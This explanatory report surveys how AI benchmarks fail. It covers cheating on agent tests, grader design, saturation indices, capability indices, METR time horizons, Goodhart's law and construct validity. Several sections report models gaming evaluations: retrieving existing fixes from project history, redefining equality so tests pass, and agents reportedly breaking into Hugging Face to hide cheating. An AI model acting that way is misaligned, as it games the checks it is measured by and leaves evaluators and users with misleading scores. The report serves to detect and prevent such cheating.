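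These results don't mean the published scores on the ten benchmarks are false. BenchJack was designed only to get credit without doing the work, whereas most models under test try to solve the task. An audit can also miss flaws. The creators of Terminal-Bench 2.0 spent an average of three hours reviewing each task and had an AI agent try to cheat on every one. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor then had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, check the tasks. It flagged 15. Gabor dismissed two as false alarms and could not assess three. In one of the other ten, the agent was supposed to recover lost changes to a website, but copies of the finished files were already in a folder it could read.

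### What models actually did

Only the records of real runs can show how much cheating a published score contains. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) examined 3,810 runs that had passed tasks in five agent benchmarks. AI judges read each run, and the team counted a violation only if they found evidence of a deliberate act aimed at the grade. To compare models, they used tasks that all the models in a group had passed, and counted a task if any passing attempt on it involved a violation.

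On SWE-bench Pro, the violation rate rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most violations involved reading the original programmers' fix in the project's stored history. The rate then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the rates given in the text were much lower, from zero to 13%, so a model's rate on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rate on another.

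The fall in measured cheating among the newest models may not be entirely due to better behaviour. Luo and colleagues did not standardise the set-ups, and some newer models may have had less access to the project history or the internet. METR warned in 2025 that training a model against a cheating detector could teach it to cheat less visibly, and that evaluators should look more carefully if obvious cases stopped appearing. Evaluators therefore need to confirm a rate of zero with a method that doesn't depend on the same kind of judge.

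Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, checked more directly how much cheating raises a score. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the company audited Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro and found that the model had retrieved an existing fix in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor then sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to gmagazine.

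The score fell by 14 points. It would have fallen much further, to about 32%, if every copied fix had become a failure, so the model must have solved most of those tasks, or a similar number of others, without copying. The drop may even overstate the effect of cheating, because restricting internet access can also block legitimate uses such as reading documentation.

Cheating can account for more of the score on other benchmarks. Gabor cites a finding by the creators of GSO, which tests how well models make software run faster, that more than half of o3's apparent solutions and all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were reward hacks. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that OpenAI agents went outside the test in July 2026, breaking into Hugging Face's systems to hide their cheating from a check that did not exist.

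### What developers say they do

A developer can notice the problem when a model's score on one benchmark rises suddenly. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin of the AI company Poolside, describes a model in training whose SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, and they found the model had learned to use the project history.

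Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that all four agent benchmarks it used could be cheated in this way or through web searches. Poolside removed the project history from the affected tests and offered its fixes to the benchmarks' owners. It also had an AI judge and human reviewers check the runs behind its scores, and reported no significant reward hacking. Readers have to trust that account unless they can see the runs.

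Independent evaluators take similar steps. METR tries to exclude successful reward hacks from its reported results, though it says it may miss some. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI says it is moving its coding tests fully offline. Its cybersecurity tests will still allow software installation and approved websites, because people doing that work legitimately use both. CAISI has also clarified its instructions to warn that crashing a server with a general attack, instead of through the specified flaw, counts as a failure. METR's experience with o3 suggests that such a rule needs enforcement as well as clear wording.

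### Protecting the grader

The most reliable defence is to separate the agent from the grader. A tester can stop the agent, copy only its finished work into a clean environment, and run the checks there. The answers and scoring code should never be in the agent's environment, and the grader should treat everything it receives from the agent as untrusted. Restoring the original tests, as SWE-bench Verified does, provides only partial separation. It blocked the edits that CAISI saw, but BenchJack got past it through files that the harness did not restore.

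Patching a benchmark often fails if its original design is weak. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent repair the ten benchmarks, and the repairs stopped nearly all the original attacks. But when BenchJack searched for new attacks, the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four had better separation and clearer scoring from the start. After further rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of their tasks remained vulnerable, and none did on WebArena and OSWorld.

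Luo and colleagues found a similar problem on a smaller scale. They removed a solution from one task's project history and confirmed that the old shortcut no longer worked. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts. After a repair, a tester therefore has to repeat the old attack and also run fresh agents. Fresh runs also show whether the task is still possible. When the team blocked internet access in a task about modelling an industrial robot, agents solved it in only one of nine attempts, but they did so without cheating.

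Running an agent that does nothing is an easy way to test the grader. The agent should score zero, or whatever the designers expect for doing nothing. Slides for *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* report that such an agent could pass tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. This can happen when the right response is to refuse a request, because the grader treats an unchanged database as evidence of a correct decision. The slides also list giving every possible answer as a way to pass, so testers should try that too.

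### Reading the runs and reporting both scores

Even with a well-protected grader, testers need a way to find suspect runs. METR first looked for unusually high scores, but this doesn't work for tasks that are only marked pass or fail. It also used an AI model to flag suspicious runs. On one set of runs, both methods caught the same two cases, the AI model alone caught two more, and the score check alone caught one. CAISI combines several AI reviewers, gives them the intended solution, and has people check the successful cases they find.

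People can also disagree about whether a run earned its pass. Two Scale AI researchers independently judged 39 runs and agreed on 34. Testers should therefore publish their rules and, where possible, the runs. CAISI notes that public records on SWE-bench let outsiders check old leaderboard entries after they discovered the problem with project histories.

Testers also have to decide how to score suspect runs. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, for a score of 60%, but 20 of those passes are suspect. If the tester counts the suspect passes as failures, the score is 40%. If the tester removes those tasks, the score is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Removing tasks can distort a comparison between models, because each model is then scored on a different set of tasks.

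Counting suspect passes as failures removes the reward for cheating, but it may underestimate what the model can do. In Cursor's test, the model scored 87.1% with every pass counted, and would have scored about 32% if copied fixes had counted as failures. Its 73.0% on the sealed test is a better estimate of its ability to repair software without looking up the answer. Testers should publish scores with and without suspect runs, and repeat the test with the shortcut closed when the two are far apart. *OWE-Bench* provides a list of the deliberate exploits it found and the credit each run received, so anyone can recalculate the scores without those runs.

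## Why do benchmarks stop separating the best models, and how can progress still be followed?

Even a benchmark that nobody has gamed stops separating the best models once they can do nearly all of its tasks. In a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, the leading models' scores were close together on 29. Researchers can still follow progress by linking old tests to new ones through models tested on both, or by rating tasks by how long they take people. Both methods showed fast progress in 2026, and they need a continuing supply of harder tasks.

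### How long benchmarks last

The ImageNet benchmark lasted for more than a decade. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), the best system classified 91% of its photographs correctly in 2021, and the record rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022. The article describes that year's AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of AI. The Index's researchers looked at about 50 benchmarks and saw minimal progress on most of them, often because scores had already reached 80 to 90%.

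Newer tests have gone from hard to nearly solved in about two years. When GPQA Diamond appeared in November 2023, GPT-4 answered 38.8% of its questions correctly. About two years later, Akhtar and colleagues listed five models that scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. Scores on FrontierMath rose from about 2% at its release to near-perfect on its hardest tier in a similar time.

Ott and colleagues had already found in a 2022 survey that saturation was common. Scores on popular benchmarks tended to rise quickly after release and then flatten. But as Akhtar and colleagues point out, the survey did not define saturation numerically or analyse its causes.

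### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index that compares the gap between first and fifth place with the uncertainty in that gap. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of questions, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n).

The index is then

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

An index near 1 means the gap between the leading models is small compared with the uncertainty, and an index near 0 means the leaders are clearly separated. The authors call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

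On MATH-500, OpenAI's o3 ranked first with 99.2% and Claude Opus 4 ranked fifth with 98.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, calculated using the square root of 500 (22.4). The 1-point gap is 0.30 standard errors, so the index is exp(−0.09), or 0.92.

Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n, where the usual formula for a standard error divides by n, so that a few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions do not dominate the results. In effect, their formula treats MATH-500 as a test with 22 questions. The last column below shows their five worked cases recalculated with n.

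| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Published index | Index with the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The usual standard error formula understates uncertainty because leaderboards mix harnesses and scores vary between runs. But there is no clear statistical reason why the error should be 4.7 times larger on a 500-question test and 10 times larger on a 10,000-question one, as the √n rule implies. The paper also treats any gap below 1.96 standard errors as a tie. With its larger errors, even the 11.4-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam counts as a tie, although that gap is almost nine standard errors wide under the usual formula.

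The choice of formula has little effect on how benchmarks rank by saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula on all 60 benchmarks, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the old one, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore a reasonable way to rank benchmarks by how close together the top models score, but their June 2026 count of 29 out of 60 with high or very high saturation depends heavily on the √n rule.

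The formula also doesn't measure how close the leaders are to the ceiling, although Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation requires them to be near it. It uses the best score so far instead of the ceiling, so a benchmark gets a high index whenever its leaders' scores are close together, however low they are. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, although its leaders score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this case as stagnation, so some of the 29 benchmarks may still have room for better models. LiveBench's leaders have similar scores even though it regularly replaces its questions.

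### What predicts saturation

To find out why some benchmarks saturate sooner than others, the team reviewed 61 documents that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. These mentioned 190 benchmarks. The team kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring and current leaderboards, required most of them to appear in at least five reports, and added some to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, size, languages, answer format and how its authors made the questions.

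The paper hypothesizes that benchmarks saturate faster if they are public, English-only, written by machines, limited to fixed answers, old and popular, or built from templates. When the team put these properties and benchmark size into one statistical model, only age and size had consistent effects. Older benchmarks were more saturated and larger ones less. Citation counts had little effect once the model included age, and multilingual tests looked more durable mainly because they were newer.

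Part of the effect of size comes from the formula. The standard error is smaller for a larger test, so the index is lower even if the gap between the leaders is the same. Larger tests do separate models better, but this study can't show how much of the effect is real.

Akhtar and colleagues attribute the effect of a benchmark's age to years of developers repeatedly tuning models against it. A simpler explanation is that older tests were written to challenge weaker models. A test from 2019 would then saturate even if nobody had tuned a model to it. A single snapshot of the leaderboards can't distinguish between these explanations. Akhtar and colleagues recommend following leaderboards continuously, which would at least show whether scores rise faster on heavily used tests than on equally hard tests that few developers use.

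Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but this finding is also weak because it covers only eight private benchmarks. If four of the eight were saturated, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 16% to 84%, so the comparison could have missed even a large protective effect. Keeping a test set private can prevent leaks, but models can still saturate it by getting better at the task.

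The evidence is thin for another claim in the paper's abstract, that expert curation makes benchmarks more resilient. The authors say that age confounds several comparisons, including the one between human-written and other benchmarks, and curation had no consistent effect in the combined model. Their June slides list four safeguards that did not help and do not mention expert curation.

Some of the data contain mistakes, though they may not be important. An example table lists 564 questions for GPQA Diamond, which has 198. Correcting this would raise the benchmark's index from about 0.80 to 0.88 but leave it in the same category.

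### Why all zeros are as uninformative as all 100s

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, relate a model's ability to its score with an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise with ability.

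Suppose that α is 1 and that two models differ in ability by one unit. If the test's difficulty equals the weaker model's ability, the models score 50% and 73%, and a short test is enough to tell them apart. If the test is much too hard, with a difficulty five units above the weaker model's ability and four above the stronger model's, they score 0.7% and 1.8%. If it is much too easy, with a difficulty four units below the weaker model's ability and five below the stronger model's, they score 98.2% and 99.3%. The gap on both the hard and easy tests is 1.1 points, or about one question in a hundred.

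A question gives α²p(1 − p) of information about a model's ability, where p is the model's chance of answering correctly and α is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The information is greatest when p is 50% and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 100%. Measuring ability to the same precision therefore takes about 25 times as many questions when a model scores 1% or 99% as when it scores 50%.

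A benchmark can't separate two models if it is far too hard or too easy for both, and Ho and colleagues give an example of each case. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

A score of exactly zero also looks more certain than it is. The usual formula gives it a standard error of zero, but a model that fails all 100 independent tasks could still have a true success rate of about 3%.

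A test on which every model scores zero may become useful as models improve, but only if its tasks are possible. Zero scores don't show whether a task is very hard or broken, so the designers need other evidence, such as a solution from a person who worked under the same conditions.

### Making a test last longer

One remedy for saturation is to start with a very hard test. El Filali and Bedar recommend that leading models score between 0.1% and 10% when a benchmark is released, and consider it already obsolete if the best model starts at 80%. They also cite Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench and suggests imagining a test so hard that models start at −200%, meaning they could improve greatly and still get nothing right.

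Starting this low makes the test less useful at first. At a success rate of 0.1%, a model would solve, on average, one task in every two runs of a 500-task benchmark. With Press's approach, researchers would learn nothing about how models differ until the models had improved a lot. A starting score near 10% already separates some models and leaves most of the scale for measuring later progress.

The spread of difficulty also matters. Under the S-shaped curve, if the best models' ability grows by g units a year, the time they take to go from 5% to 95% is

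T = 5.9 / (αg) years.

Ho and colleagues estimated g at about 0.55. At that value, a benchmark with a slope of 5 would last 2.1 years, and one with a slope of 2.5 would last 4.3 years. Designers can flatten the slope by mixing easier and harder tasks, but similar models then get closer scores. Near the middle of the range, two models 0.1 units apart would differ by about 12 points on the steeper test and 6 on the flatter one.

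Adding questions reduces the margin of error, but testers would need about 2,300 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between scores of 98% and 99% if they compared only the totals. Even a few errors in the answer key could hide a difference that small. Akhtar and colleagues also suggest reporting results for separate skills, because two models with the same total may have different weaknesses, though each score then rests on fewer questions.

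Harder questions reveal more about the best models, but they take more work to write and check. If designers keep only the questions that current models fail, a larger share of the remaining questions will have wrong answer keys, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam.

When every leading model can finish the tasks, testers can still compare how much time or money each one uses. The differences can be large. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, found a ninefold gap in cost on Online Mind2Web. But a company can cut its prices without changing the model, and low cost on easy tasks is weak evidence about performance on harder ones. Counting steps or tokens avoids the problem with prices, though it can favour a model that checks its work less.

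Eventually the owner has to revise or retire the test. Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting the conditions for this in advance, such as an index staying above a fixed level. They warn that benchmark lists in regulations are especially likely to go out of date, because tests may saturate faster than governments can update the lists.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, by Blair Hudson of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, describes a way to phase out old tests automatically. It combines 452 benchmarks and gives each the weight

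w = discrimination × coverage × recency.

Discrimination is the spread of the ten best scores among models from the past 12 months. Coverage is the share of recent models with a reported score, and recency depends on how new those models are. All three run from 0 to 1. A benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054, although it separates the best models well.

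As the top scores on a test converge, its weight falls towards zero, so nobody has to decide when to retire it. But scores on a small, noisy test can be widely spread by chance alone, and the formula would give that test more weight as a result. The formula also gives little weight to specialised tests that few developers report. Hudson acknowledges that these could include financial compliance tests that matter to a bank.

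### Linking old tests to new ones

Retiring a benchmark ends its series of scores. A new model may never be tested on the old benchmark, and an old model may no longer be available to test on the new one. The two models can still be compared if other models have scores on both benchmarks.

Suppose the old test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Models A and B took both tests, while model C took only the new one.

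| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73.1% | 4.7% | 1.0 |
| B | 88.1% | 26.9% | 2.0 |
| C | not tested | 88.1% | 3.5 |

The formula ln(p / (1 − p)) turns a score p back into α(C − D), the slope times the gap between ability and difficulty. It gives 1 for A and 2 for B on the old test, and −3 for A and −1 for B on the new one. One more unit of ability therefore raises the result on the new test by 2, so its slope is 2. B's result of −1 then means that its ability is half a unit below the new test's difficulty, which must be 2.5.

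Model C's score of 88.1% converts to 2. Dividing by the slope puts C one unit above the test's difficulty, at 3.5, which makes it 2.5 units more capable than A. The method also predicts that C would score about 97% on the old test. Ratings from games between models work in a similar way, allowing comparisons between models that have never played each other.

An error in a shared model's score affects every estimate linked through that model. If leaked questions raised B's score on the new test from 26.9% to 40%, the estimate for C would fall from 3.5 to 2.9, even though C's own score had not changed. Using more shared models makes the estimates less sensitive to an error in any one score.

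The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Ho and colleagues fixed them by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, with a different numerical scale. The 2025 paper, which Google DeepMind funded and co-wrote, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models, each with results on at least four of the 38 benchmarks. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

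In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the published index, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record of 169. In September, Epoch AI had estimated the trend at about 14 points a year, so the 5-point gain equals about four months of progress. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new record within days.

The index assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but use it for simplicity. The assumption works fairly well on average, and the statistical model behind the index accounted for about 81% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models tended to do better.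 A developer that improves only at coding can therefore raise its index, and the size of the rise depends on how many coding tests the index includes.

The basic curve also runs from 0 to 100%, but guessing gives about 25% on a four-option test, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Many of the scores come from outside sources, which don't always use the same harness for every model. Each benchmark has a single difficulty for all years. If later models have practised on similar tasks, the test is easier for them, and the difference appears in the fit as greater ability.

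Linking tests doesn't remove the need for hard ones. Ho and colleagues warn that they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models scored near the bottom of the curve on them. Scores near the top are also imprecise. A score of 95% on FrontierMath's hardest tier places a model on the index only to within about 4 points, so the record of 174 needs support from other tests that the leading models aren't yet close to solving.

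A rise from 169 to 174 also may not represent the same improvement as a rise from 129 to 134. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way degrees Celsius do. On this index, the equal spacing comes from the choice of curve. If Epoch AI stretched the upper part of the scale and reshaped every benchmark's curve to match, the predicted scores would not change. The order of the models, including whether a new model beat the old record, is more reliable than the distances between them.

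A high rank on the index doesn't guarantee good work outside the benchmarks either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the organisation's standard for its employees.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, which is easier to picture. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. It describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. A model with a ten-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes people ten hours, and it fails at half of such tasks.

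As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit an S-shaped curve to each model's successes and failures. If H is the model's horizon and t is the human time for a task, the chance of success can be written as

p = σ(β(log H − log t)).

This resembles Epoch AI's formula, with H in place of ability and t in place of difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, while Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the models' scores.

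Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. It then succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. For a buyer who needs 80% reliability, the model's horizon is one hour instead of four, so a quoted horizon has to be stated with its success rate.

METR has had to keep adding longer tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In the January 2026 update, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the margins of error for the newest models, which had failed too few of the old tasks for METR to tell where their limits were.

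Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Those two figures alone imply a doubling every 4.2 months, but they come from different task sets, and METR's trend uses many more models.

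The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference in speed between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

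The doubling time is more stable because many errors cancel out. If METR's testers were all twice as fast as typical experts, every horizon would be half as long as it should be, but the ratio between two models' horizons would stay the same. The errors would not cancel if METR had given the hardest tasks to its fastest testers, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data.

Horizons on benchmark tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from models' scores on Epoch AI's index with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The comparison tests METR's own measurements only indirectly, because it converts index scores into time horizons. Ho and colleagues found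 a close fit between the two scales (R² = 0.85), but only for models available by 2025. Still, the conversion alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Work inside a company also has unclear goals and results that are hard to check, both of which are mostly absent from METR's main tasks.

METR warns in the title of its report that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". One likely reason is the amount of expert work required. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon will grow to about 270 hours within a year, or nearly seven working weeks. Having three experts attempt each of 30 such tasks would take about 24,000 hours of skilled work, and the results might be out of date before they had finished.

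Another difficulty is that much important work has no answer that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tests that METR added for this reason. In one, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Since every design failed, the second test shows a weakness in current models but not which model is closest to succeeding.

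## When a score rises, how much has the ability risen?

Ability usually rises by less than the score. If models differ as much in their luck with a particular test as they do in ability, a model chosen for a 10-point lead is on average only 5 points better. Software maintainers who reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed a leading coding benchmark would have rejected about half of them. But a score can also rise sharply because ability has. The steepest rise of 2026 was on FrontierMath, and AI also solved hundreds of open mathematical problems that year.

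### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of the law in 2018: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates regressional Goodhart with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with skill, so the tallest candidates are less exceptional in skill than in height. A buyer who picks the top model on a leaderboard has the same problem, because high scores come partly from ability and partly from questions that happen to suit the model.

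In extremal Goodhart, a measure is a good guide over the usual range but not beyond it. Errors in a benchmark's answer key can cause this. Over most of the scale a higher score reflects ability, but a model can gain the last few points only by matching those errors. *Embedded Agency* says this form of Goodhart's law is harder to anticipate because the change is sudden.

Causal Goodhart occurs when people raise a measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the hypothetical example of an automatic grader that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be longer. Training a model to score well with this grader produces longer answers but not better ones. Practice at choosing among lettered options raises a model's MMLU score without teaching it any law or medicine.

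Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone, or the model itself, manipulates the measure. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considered its models too weak to do this but expected that later ones might. Three years later, researchers built ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks with incorrect tests. *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* describes one test that requires a function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. Models can pass these tests only by cheating, which GPT-5 did in 76% of cases. Some models redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

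### How much of a lead is real

The regressional form lends itself to calculation. Let A be the amount by which a model's ability exceeds the average, in score points. Let L be its test-specific luck, meaning the points it gains or loses because these items suit it better or worse than other items testing the same ability. The model's lead over the average score is then S = A + L. If A and L vary independently and follow normal curves, the expected ability behind a given lead is

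E[A | S] = S × Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(L)).

If the two vary equally, the fraction is one half, so a model chosen for scoring 10 points above average has an expected ability 5 points above average.

Chance in Chatbot Arena's votes also makes a winner's real lead smaller, on average, than its measured lead, but more votes reduce this error. Repeating a test doesn't reduce L, because the same items suit the same model every time, but averaging scores across several differently built tests does. If a model's luck on each of k tests is independent, the fraction becomes Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(L)/k). When Var(A) and Var(L) are equal, a model that leads by 10 points on the average of four tests is expected to be 8 points better.

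Researchers can estimate the fraction of a lead on a real benchmark that comes from ability by giving many models a second test of the same ability. If luck varies equally on both tests and is independent between them, the correlation between the scores equals Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(L)). A correlation of 0.8 would mean that about 80% of a typical lead comes from ability. However, if both tests are multiple-choice, a knack for multiple-choice questions raises both scores, and the calculation counts it as ability.

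All of this assumes nobody is trying to increase L. A developer who tunes a model to the test raises L, so less than half of the model's lead may come from ability, even when ability and luck vary equally among untuned models.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the harm from pushing a measure ever higher depends on how often very large measurement errors occur. If errors follow a normal distribution, the highest scorer is still the best choice. When huge errors are common enough, an extreme score is more likely to come from an extreme error than from extreme ability. Pushing the measure further can then be useless for the real goal or harmful to it, which they call weak and strong Goodhart respectively.

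A flaw in a grader can cause this kind of error. Suppose 99 versions of a model score close to 50% without cheating, and one more scores 100% because it has learned to mark its own work as correct. A developer who picks the version with the highest score will choose that one, even though its ability is below average.

### When the name promises more than the items

A benchmark's name usually describes a broader ability than its items test. Tests of mathematical reasoning often ask only for short answers, because a program can check them. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that FrontierMath accepts only whole numbers and other easily described objects, such as matrices. It argues that short-answer contests such as the AIME usually require different skills from proof-based contests and from mathematicians' work. A solver can often get the right number by spotting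 a pattern, without being able to prove that it holds.

"Software engineering" can likewise mean passing a fixed set of tests. According to Epoch AI, a repair in SWE-bench Verified must pass the tests that the original fix made pass, without breaking those that already passed. Engineers also have to find out what a vague request means, decide whether the change is worth making, and write code that their colleagues can maintain. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* adds that programmers write such tests to check a particular change, not to recognise every valid solution.

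Psychologists use several criteria to judge whether a test measures the ability it is named for, and Bean and colleagues applied them to language-model benchmarks. A test has face validity if it looks like a sensible measure of the ability, and content validity if its items cover every important part of it. It has ecological validity if it is relevant to real settings, and predictive validity if its scores predict later performance. It has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with scores on tests of different ones.

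The team started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and screening by GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522. 29 specialists then kept 445 and answered a set of questions about each.

Most of the papers (78%) defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in plain English. Exact matching contributed to the score in 81% of them. Only 16% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

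The review's best-known result, that 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, is a generous count because it includes papers that merely suggested their design was closer to what users want. Only 35% compared their results with another benchmark of a similar ability, and 31% with a more realistic setting. These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The review also stops in 2024, before most of today's agent benchmarks.

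Several of the eight recommendations by Bean and colleagues would narrow the gap between what a benchmark's name suggests and what its items test. They advise designers to state what they leave out, measure the parts of a broad ability separately, and check whether the test requires skills it isn't meant to measure. For example, 21% of the benchmarks require a structured answer format, and a model that reasons well may still get the format wrong. Testing the format on its own, or allowing another try, shows whether the reasoning or the format was at fault.

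### Would a maintainer accept the code?

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the automatic grading of SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of maintainers, the people who look after the software. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 repairs written by five AI models, and accepted each one or asked for changes. 265 of the repairs had passed the tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written the code.

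The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs. Their projects had accepted all 47, but the maintainers now accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an acceptance rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

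METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 repairs, the 95% interval around that figure extends about 13 points each way, so an acceptance rate of 34% could mean an adjusted score between 42% and 62%. Even at 62%, a gap would remain.

Some of the rejected repairs had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the software or didn't fix the original problem. Tests rarely made the opposite mistake of failing a valid repair in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed failed repairs for 27 problems and found a valid repair for only one problem. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many more overly strict tests, but it looked specifically at problems that a strong model had trouble solving.

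The study's evidence is less clear on how fast usable work improved. Benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that led the field when they were released, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. Scores overstated the share of acceptable repairs, but the overstatement may not have been growing.

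Acceptance rates can also miss real progress. They hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, yet on many problems the newer model's code failed only on quality, where the older model's had failed the tests. METR doesn't regard its results as a limit on what models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

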